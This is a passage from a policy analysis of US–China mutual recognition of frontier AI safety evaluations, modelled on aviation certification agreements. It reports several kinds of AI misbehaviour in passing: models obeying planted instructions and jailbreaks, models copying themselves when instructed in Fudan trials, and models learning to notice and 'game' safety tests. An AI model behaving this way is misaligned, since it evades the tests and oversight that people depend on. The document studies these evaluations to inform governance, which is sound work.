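Later work has mostly taken other approaches. Trager returned to aviation in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), but to study safety programmes run by companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the certification proposal but recommends a treaty instead, under which a network of safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause the development of a dangerous model. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) also looks to ICAO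 and the maritime organisation, but it warns against simply copying existing institutions and prefers a system centred on the United Nations.

### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than these proposals in one respect, because its AI Act already provides for recognition. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, an organisation outside the Union may do this work if its country has an agreement with the Union. It must meet the same requirements as a European notified body or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

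If the EU made such an agreement with Japan, a Japanese organisation could check a Japanese face-recognition system against the EU's rules and approve it for sale in the EU, without a European body having to repeat the work. Japan would not have to adopt the EU's rules at home. As in the aviation agreement, the importer keeps its own standards and accepts someone else's finding that a product meets them.

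*Article 39*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to that article of the EU AI Act, includes the Act's stated reason for the provision, which is that the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourage recognition of competent assessors wherever they are based.

The provision has applied since August 2025, but no agreement under it appears to exist. The Union has older recognition agreements with several countries, including Japan and the United States, for products such as telecommunications equipment, and would have to extend these to AI or negotiate new ones. There has been little urgency, since member states have been slow to designate their own assessment bodies.

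Article 39 would do little for frontier models even with an agreement in place. It belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems. General-purpose models are covered in a separate chapter, and notified bodies do not certify them. If a company built a face-recognition product on a frontier model, the notified body would assess the product for that use, but not whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen.

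The Act's approach differs from the FCC's treatment of Chinese laboratories. It requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies whose systems they assess, but has no general ban on foreign state ownership. A Chinese state institute could therefore qualify in principle, but the Union would first have to make the political decision to sign an agreement with China.

### The closest proposal for the United States and China

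The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published the clearest recent call for recognition. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and evaluating models jointly, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who co-wrote the 2023 certification proposal. Contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, the British Standards Institution and CAICT, whose electronics laboratory lost its American recognition in February. The report does not represent any government's position.

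One proposal puts joint work first so that evaluators can make their results comparable, and it calls for common rules on test conditions and on presenting results. Evaluators would state the limits of their work and report a model's capabilities separately from the danger that remains with its safeguards on. They would review the model again after a major update.

This is a sensible foundation for recognition, but the report does not specify how similar two countries' results must be before one relies on the other's, or who would decide.

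The report also assessed how well prepared 24 countries, including the United States and China, were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of them, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. The measure combines all three tasks, so even these countries may not recognise each other's evaluations of frontier models.

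Common tests could spare AI developers duplicated work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that developers would prefer some harmonisation between government institutes. A developer facing five institutes with five sets of tests is in much the same position as an aircraft manufacturer seeking approval in five countries. The argument is weaker for the United States and China, because their institutes do not routinely test the other country's unreleased models, so there is little duplicated work to avoid.

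*Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, offered mobile roaming as a model. Phones work abroad because networks share technical standards, and he thinks uniform AI standards would likewise benefit every country. The comparison supports making products compatible, but it is a poor guide to recognising safety findings. When a phone doesn't meet the standard, its owner notices at once because it fails to connect, whereas a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed may stay hidden until someone uses it.

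Neither government appears to have proposed recognising the other's evaluations. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent asked for more transparency between the two leading AI powers before the September 2026 talks. The incident channel the two governments agreed on that month requires less trust than recognition, because a government can act on an alert without accepting anyone's judgement that a model is safe.

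### The case against recognition

Some objections concern who would sign and carry out an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that, in both countries, expertise in evaluating models and the authority to make decisions often belong to different people. No single American institution clearly controls evaluations, release decisions and diplomacy on AI risk. The aviation agreement depended on the FAA and the CAAC, each of which could examine a design and approve or refuse it. Without a similar pair of agencies, a recognised AI finding might reach an office with no power to act on it.

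The two governments also test for different things. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) points out that Chinese security assessments are closely tied to information control, while the American plans concern national security, cyberattacks and safety. Washington would have no use for a finding that a model avoids politically sensitive topics. This rules out recognising whole certificates, but the two sides could recognise each other's findings on a subject that worries both, such as whether a model helps users make biological weapons.

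*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that a group including China work on standards for processes and management, such as plans for responding to incidents. It considers standards for testing products, and thresholds for acceptable risk, best suited to like-minded countries. On this view, the United States and China might start more modestly by recognising that an evaluator keeps proper records and isolates dangerous tests, and leave recognition of its conclusions about models for later.

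Secrecy would also hinder recognition. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from the friendly international network, and they would presumably share less with China. A government that learns only the result of a secret test has little reason to believe it, so recognition would work worst for the weapons-related evaluations that matter most.

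*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and Mindermann, 2025) looks for areas of cooperation that would not spread dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, and finds that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores how verification could make each country more confident that the other is keeping shared commitments. Verification could make recognition easier, for example by proving that the model an institute tested is the one the company released, but it could not prove that the institute tried hard enough to find the model's dangerous abilities.

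A certificate may also rest on the developer's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning against this. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. A foreign government that recognised such an AI certificate would accept the same conflict of interest without being able to supervise the company. It could avoid much of this problem by recognising only findings from independent evaluators.

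The broadest objection is that an agreement is not achievable. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that mutually binding US–China agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now. It recommends that each country reduce the dangers for its own reasons while learning about the other's safety practices. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* takes up this approach and proposes regular exchanges of evaluations and safety methods, without either side demanding concessions in return. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, likewise favours cross-border investigation of incidents without automatic recognition of another country's approvals.

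This objection is strong against the 2023 proposal, which relies on trade bans. It is weaker against an agreement like the aviation one, which either side can leave on 60 days' notice and which let the FAA withhold its trust for twelve years. The parallel approach might prepare the two governments for such an agreement, because each would learn how the other tests models before deciding whether to rely on the results.

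### Who is judged, by what standard, and what failure costs

| Arrangement | Who or what is judged | Whose standards | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A country's system of oversight | An international minimum | Loss of trade in AI products, and perhaps of chips |
| Article 39 | A foreign assessment body, then the systems it checks | The EU's | The body cannot approve systems for the EU, or the system cannot be sold there |
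| World Internet Conference | A model, through evaluation results | Shared protocols, still to be written | Corrective work, retesting and possible limits on use |
| The 2017 aviation procedures | The other regulator, then each design | The importing country's | More review, or no certificate for the design |

Judging a whole country would force an awkward choice on the United States and China. The United States might trust Chinese findings on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons, and a single certificate could not reflect that difference. Article 39 and the aviation procedures are more flexible because the importing side chooses which body to trust, then has it apply the importer's own rules.

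Aviation's penalties would carry over less well to AI. An aircraft manufacturer that fails validation loses a market, which gives it a strong reason to fix the design. A company that gives away a model's weights may have no foreign sales to lose. The other government could still learn from a bad finding what to defend against, but only if the first government was willing to report it.

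## The American and Chinese systems for evaluating frontier models

As of December 2026, frontier AI would not meet the 2005 agreement's first requirement, that the two countries' standards and systems be sufficiently equivalent or compatible. China requires companies to get approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, but its officials mostly check whether the chatbot produces forbidden content. American evaluators test for dangerous abilities, but no federal law requires developers to let them. The two systems are most alike in how they test hacking ability, since evaluators in both countries give models similar tasks and publish the scores.

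### What American evaluators can require

CAISI, the main federal evaluator, is part of the standards agency NIST. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI's page on the NIST website now has a matching name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

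CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses the models of "adversary" countries, including for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system). But it cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. It also doesn't have a firm legal footing yet, though the Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would establish it in statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

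Even if Congress let CAISI block releases, CAISI could use that power only as fast as it could test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about one proposed framework. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government staff might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both laws define a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, while the federal draft has no such limit. When the two laws were still bills,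 the Carnegie Endowment described their common core as transparency, meaning that a developer must explain how it assesses and reduces risks but the state does not test the model itself.

Developers therefore still set most American standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each define their own danger levels, and nothing requires them to agree. CAISI has begun to write common methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user. A Chinese official who wanted to compare standards would first have to ask which American ones to use.

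### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

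The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, which had drawn opposition mostly for its treatment of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would displace so much state law. The July bill was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that it would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

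Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it the most similar of the three to aircraft certification. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

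Any of these laws would give China an American regulator to deal with, which it lacks now. The MONITOR Act would help recognition most, because an agency that must approve each model could use a foreign finding. Offices other than CAISI can also claim responsibility for the subject. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members.

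### What China approves before release

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a service able to influence opinion. In practice, the company tests its model and sends the results to a provincial office, which runs its own checks before passing the file to Beijing. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

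The regulator can inspect a provider and ask where its training data came from, order it to suspend a service, and have foreign services blocked. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally, and they don't clearly cover a company that only posts a model's weights for download.

A technical document of February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks to test for, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or divide the country. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.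 The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

These pass marks are clearer than any in American rules, and a foreign evaluator could apply them. But they would work badly for weapons, because someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can keep asking. If a model complied at random 5% of the time, 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The document urges providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it gives no test for any of these.

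The national AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers such dangers more fully. It discusses nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. CAISI and the American developers have much the same worries, but the framework is guidance that sets no thresholds and doesn't require anyone to run tests.

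### Chinese work on weapons, hacking and loss of control

Research institutes do most of the published Chinese testing for these dangers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published a framework for managing frontier risks. Its "red line" thresholds mark dangers that nobody should accept, and its "yellow line" thresholds give early warning that a model is approaching a red line. American developers' frameworks work in a broadly similar way.

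The laboratory then tested recent models from both countries in seven areas, including hacking, biology and chemistry, deception, and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed a red line or the yellow line for hacking, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry, and thought a firmer answer would require more detailed study of how an attacker might use the models. Anthropic was similarly cautious about Mythos 5.1 a year later.

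The companies have also made promises, though these are not enforceable. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the frontier safety commitments, which included publishing a safety framework. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that CAICT had helped organise, which included testing models for dangers before release.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, represents much of this work abroad. The association is useful for meetings, but the Cyberspace Administration decides whether a model may be released, and it has built its testing around content. An American government that wanted a Chinese finding on biological weapons would have to choose between evaluators who study the subject and the regulator with authority over releases.

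### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. It tests the models itself and does not rely on official Chinese findings, so its reports do not amount to recognition of Chinese evaluations. CAISI needed no permission for most of these evaluations because the developers had published the models' weights.

| Chinese model | Published | Main result on ability |
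|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% on a set of hacking challenges; GPT-5 scored 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | 32% at building exploits; GLM-5.2 scored 24% |

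NIST also lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The most secure DeepSeek model was on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which makes it harder for China to believe that the tests were fair.

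The later reports give more reason to trust CAISI's staff than that statement does, because they include several results that favour the Chinese models. In CAISI (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven sets of tests. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded.

The DeepSeek V4 report is also the clearest example of how two evaluators can agree on a test result and still reach different conclusions about a model. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same score. It then added tests that DeepSeek had not used, including some that no outside developer could have trained on, and concluded that V4 was about eight months behind. On one private programming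 test, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked them based on how V4 scored.

CAISI combines results from different tests using a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's reported scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of success on a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The result depends heavily on which tasks are included, so another government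 could use the same formula with its own tests and get a different gap.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the reports. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used Z.ai's mathematics prompt, and scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10% without it. On a public set of tasks that involve building attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the possible points and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2%.

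GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit, where the purpose was less obvious. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no Chinese finding to rely on in these areas.

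The biology test measures whether the model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that confidently gave useless instructions could do badly on it. So the report does not establish whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a biological weapon, which is what another government would most want to know. CAISI also did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed.

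Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in time to warn people before they could download the model. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few tests. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

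On the Chrome tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the American models. The joint report puts GLM-5.2 at 24% on these tasks, but two weeks earlier CAISI alone had measured 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference doesn't change any conclusion, but it indicates how far a score can move between two reports that CAISI worked on.

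### Chinese responses and Chinese tests of American models

Beijing has responded to the accusation that Chinese companies trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice known as distillation, but it does not appear to have disputed CAISI's scores in public. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry rejects the charge and argues that distillation is common in both countries. When American agencies named six Chinese companies in September, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the agencies' reports but called for cooperation and an end to "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

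Some Chinese commentary treats American assessments as part of a campaign against Chinese technology. In September Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report urges the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese introduction describes the report's list of threats as a way to lobby the American government to suppress China. This reading is hostile, but it is easy to hold because CAISI, besides testing foreign models, is supposed to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

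Chinese researchers also test American models. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 study covered several, and that November Concordia AI launched a service to track hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from China, the United States and Europe. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy of itself in half of their trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine out of ten. The researchers had instructed the models to copy themselves and supplied the tools, so the trials show technical ability, not an inclination to escape. These are academic results with no official standing, whereas CAISI's reports come from a government agency.

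American evaluators also have better access to models than Chinese evaluators do. They can download most leading Chinese models, and for the comparisons in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used non-public versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and a Chinese institute that gets access to a closed American model some other way can test only the public version, with its safeguards on. China therefore has more to gain from recognition than the United States, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights.

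### Where the two systems match

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Voluntary federal testing; state disclosure laws | Approval required for public services |
| Standards | Developers' own thresholds; federal methods in draft | Pass marks for content; guidance on frontier risks |
| Evaluators | CAISI, developers and private evaluators | Providers and regulators for content; institutes for frontier risks |
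| Independence | CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department | Most leading institutes depend on the state |
| Openness | CAISI publishes scores and methods, but keeps some tests private | Regulators publish approvals, not scores; institutes publish studies |
| Enforcement | State fines; no federal power to block a model | Refusal, suspension and blocking of services |

Neither CAISI nor CAICT is very independent, since each answers to a ministry that wants its own country's AI industry to succeed. The FAA had a similar conflict when it was responsible for both promoting aviation and regulating its safety. Congress removed most of the promotional duty in 1996, after a fatal airliner crash raised doubts about whether one agency could do both. That change would be a sensible precedent for CAISI, although the two countries reached the aviation agreement despite the CAAC's ties to the Chinese state.

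Both governments test how models handle political content, but with opposite aims. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English, and it counts this as censorship. An evasive answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings could help a model pass in Beijing and count against it in Washington. A Chinese filing also covers a whole service, including the filters around the model, while CAISI usually tests the weights alone on its own machines. Chinese approval of a chatbot would therefore be no evidence about the downloaded model, even if both governments cared about the same dangers.

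Neither government has an official test for loss of control. The Shanghai laboratory examines deception and self-replication, but CAISI's published reports on Chinese models don't cover them, and developers and private evaluators do most of this work in the United States. The two countries' approaches are compatible, but a regulator would have little to recognise yet. Both countries worry about biological and chemical weapons and have evaluators in this area, but the most informative tests are secret.

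American and Chinese evaluations are closest to equivalent when they test hacking. Evaluators have less to argue about because a model either takes over the target machine or does not. Researchers have also already published good tests that either country can run. The main differences are in how much effort evaluators put into a test, such as how many attempts they give the model.

### Whether the gap can close

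There is a fair case that the two countries could come to recognize each other's AI evaluations. Their aviation regulators began much further apart than their later rulebooks suggest, and the CAAC learned American methods over decades. AI evaluators in the two countries already read each other's papers and download the same tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and the Chinese companies' commitments also suggest one. Before the May summit, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argued for common benchmarks on how models behave in international crises, after finding that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, tended to escalate them.

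The institutional gaps may also be easier to close than they look. China already requires companies to submit services before launch, so its regulator could add a hacking test to that filing without creating a new system. The MONITOR Act would give the United States its own pre-launch check. CAISI has also begun, perhaps unintentionally, to build the kind of record the FAA requires before it shortens its list of concerns about the CAAC. Each time CAISI reproduces a Chinese developer's score, it learns more about how far it can trust that developer's numbers. It could do the same with scores from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

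The case against mutual recognition starts with the limits of testing. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If so, an American agency has reason to distrust a clean result, whoever ran the test. Testing is also getting harder. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models. This weakens CAISI's findings as much as Chinese ones, but a government would still rather rely on its own imperfect tests because it knows how they were run.

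AI may also change faster than the two countries can compare their standards. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, and warned that the result might not hold after the latest jumps in ability. The FAA and the CAAC needed twelve years to settle their procedures even though their rulebooks largely matched, and neither country has a rulebook for frontier AI that would stay the same for even two years.

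These objections apply most strongly to judging the two systems equivalent as a whole, which an agreement need not do. The aviation regulators began with aircraft and parts, and an AI agreement could likewise begin with tests of hacking ability and permanently exclude political content. The two governments would still have work to do first, because China's regulator does not yet require hacking tests and America's evaluator has no power to act on the results.

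## A worked example of recognising a frontier model evaluation

Suppose a Chinese company is about to release Heron, a fictional frontier model, and a Chinese government evaluator has found that Heron gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. The US government could use the routes in the 2017 aviation procedures to decide whether to rely on that finding. The example assumes that each country has a single body that can both test a model for this danger and approve or refuse it, though neither country has one now. CAISI acts as the validating authority first, and then the two countries swap roles.

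### Turning "no meaningful help" into a requirement

In aviation, the exporting country's regulator certifies that a design meets the importing country's rules, so CAISI would first have to write a rule. "No meaningful help" leaves open whom the model might help, with what task, and compared with what other source of advice.

Suppose CAISI requires two tests, both with Heron's refusals switched off. In the first, science graduates with no training in virology use Heron to plan a set of laboratory tasks, and Heron passes if they do no better than similar graduates who have only a search engine. In the second, Heron passes if it scores below 65% on 200 virology questions drawn at random from a large agreed pool. Experts would argue about both tests. But without agreed criteria like these, the Chinese evaluator would apply its own idea of meaningful help, and CAISI would be accepting a Chinese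 standard, something the FAA never did for aircraft.

The certification would be a single sentence. The FAA's procedures give the wording, with blanks for the product, the importer's requirements and the dated document that lists them. The completed sentence would certify that Heron 2.0 complies with the American requirements on biological weapons in the work plan of 1 March. The version number and the date matter most because they tie the finding to one model at one time.

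### What passes and what stays behind

An aviation application has 19 listed items, and several have obvious equivalents for AI. The list of past repair orders becomes a list of known incidents with earlier versions of Heron and how the company fixed each one. The papers on disputed points become a record of where the Chinese evaluators disagreed about a result.

| Step | What passes | What is withheld | Who decides |
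|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Description of Heron, list of tests, known incidents, proposed route | Training data and the most dangerous test questions | The Chinese evaluator proposes the route |
| Check of the application | A request for missing items | Nothing further | CAISI agrees to the route or disputes it, within 30 working days |
| Familiarisation | An explanation of the test methods and their assumptions | Detailed test records | CAISI settles the requirements |
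| Work plan | CAISI's list of what it will examine, and how closely | CAISI's own secret tests | CAISI's management |
| Review | The test records named in the plan | Records that would teach someone to make a weapon | The Chinese evaluator on most findings, CAISI on those in its plan |
| Approval | The signed certification, then the American approval | Nothing further | CAISI |

During familiarisation, the validating authority's staff may study the general methods, but they can't read test reports until a work plan is approved. This order would suit AI quite well, because CAISI's staff could learn that the Chinese evaluators gave each graduate two days with Heron, and object that two days is too short, before anyone had to hand over a sensitive record.

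Withholding test details is a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts the company's chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, and private tests of work that leads directly to harmful agents. A Chinese evaluator that sorted its tests this way could share the first group in full and the second in confidence. For the third and most dangerous group, it might share only scores.

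CAISI would then have the least evidence where it needed it most. The Chinese evaluator could help a little by sending a digital fingerprint of the sealed question file before testing begins. If the two sides ever opened the file together, the fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were good.

### Small updates, new tools and first submissions

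Heron's first submission would get a full technical validation. Suppose that CAISI approved the model and the company then changed it.

If the company changed only how Heron's app displays tables, CAISI could use the acceptance route, as an aviation regulator can for a new reading light. Engineers know that the light doesn't affect the wing, but nobody can be sure that retraining a model, even briefly, leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra lacked a refusal that earlier models had. So acceptance would have to exclude any change to the weights, filters or tools, which leaves only fairly trivial updates.

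If the company instead connected Heron to software that controls laboratory robots, CAISI could use a limited validation. The tool would count as a new use of known technology, which is one of the safety elements. CAISI's staff would examine biological tasks that use the robots and rely on the Chinese evaluator for everything else. One existing test, *ABC-Bench* (2026), measures how well models carry out multi-step biological work, including controlling liquid-handling robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders.

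Almost every early AI case would nevertheless look like Heron's first submission. An authority can call a change small only by comparing it with a version it has already approved, and at first it would have approved none. Limited validation also depends on lists of doubtful subjects that the authority writes from experience, and CAISI has never validated a Chinese biological finding. The FAA was in the same position in 2017 with most kinds of Chinese aircraft, including gliders and airships, and committed to full validation of the first application for each kind.

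The FAA counts a technology as new only if the whole agency lacks experience with it. A similar rule would not narrow an AI review much, because much of what a frontier model does is new to everyone.

The number of full reviews would depend on whether CAISI placed its trust in the company or the evaluator. In aviation, authorities trust the regulator, so a good record with one Chinese manufacturer helps the next. If AI worked the same way, CAISI might need to fully review only the first few Chinese models, provided the same evaluators had tested all the models with similar methods. If each company had to earn trust separately, limited validation might never come into regular use.

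### What released weights change

An importing country can keep an unapproved aircraft off its register, but if the company publishes Heron's weights, an American refusal won't stop anyone in America from downloading them. The US government would therefore mainly be deciding how to prepare for the model. CAISI could keep it out of government offices and warn companies that host it, and the government could tell DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully.

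Publication also lets CAISI check the Chinese finding without Chinese help, as it has done with other models. The finding would be most useful in the weeks before release. *ABC-Bench* calls for particular care with open weights because their release cannot be undone and nobody controls who has access.

The Chinese evaluator would also have to test what Heron could do after other people modify it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to match its tests to the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further) if the weights will be public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar point about specialised biology models, which an attacker with the weights could train on public biological data. CAISI would therefore need a finding about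 what Heron is able to do. It would learn very little from a Chinese finding that Heron refuses 98% of dangerous requests, because anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing.

### With the roles reversed

Suppose an American company is releasing Juniper, a fictional closed model, and CAISI has tested it. A Chinese evaluator is the validating authority.

CAISI probably could not certify that Juniper gives no meaningful help. The leading American developers already treat their models as potentially dangerous in this respect, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals, notes that OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. An honest certification would state that Juniper might give such help but its safeguards prevent it.

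A finding about safeguards is harder to pass on than a finding about ability, because the company can change a filter quickly. It is also harder for China to check. CAISI would send its certification, a description of its methods and perhaps some test records, but it would withhold the weights, its secret test questions and the details of how Juniper's filters work, because those details would help someone get around the filters. The American company would withhold the version of Juniper without safeguards, and CAISI could not share that version without the company's consent unless Congress gave it that power.

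One compromise would follow the example of EASA, whose pilots flew the C919 in Shanghai. Chinese evaluators could spend a week in an American government building, typing their own prompts into Juniper with its public safeguards on. CAISI would control what they could see, leaving the Chinese authority to decide whether that was enough. Because the visit would expose their methods, the evaluators would probably not use their best ones.

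Language would also cause trouble. The aviation procedures require the two regulators to exchange all information in English. That works for a report on a wing, but Juniper's safeguards might work in English and fail in Mandarin. The Chinese authority could sensibly require tests in both languages, and CAISI would have to find people able to run them.

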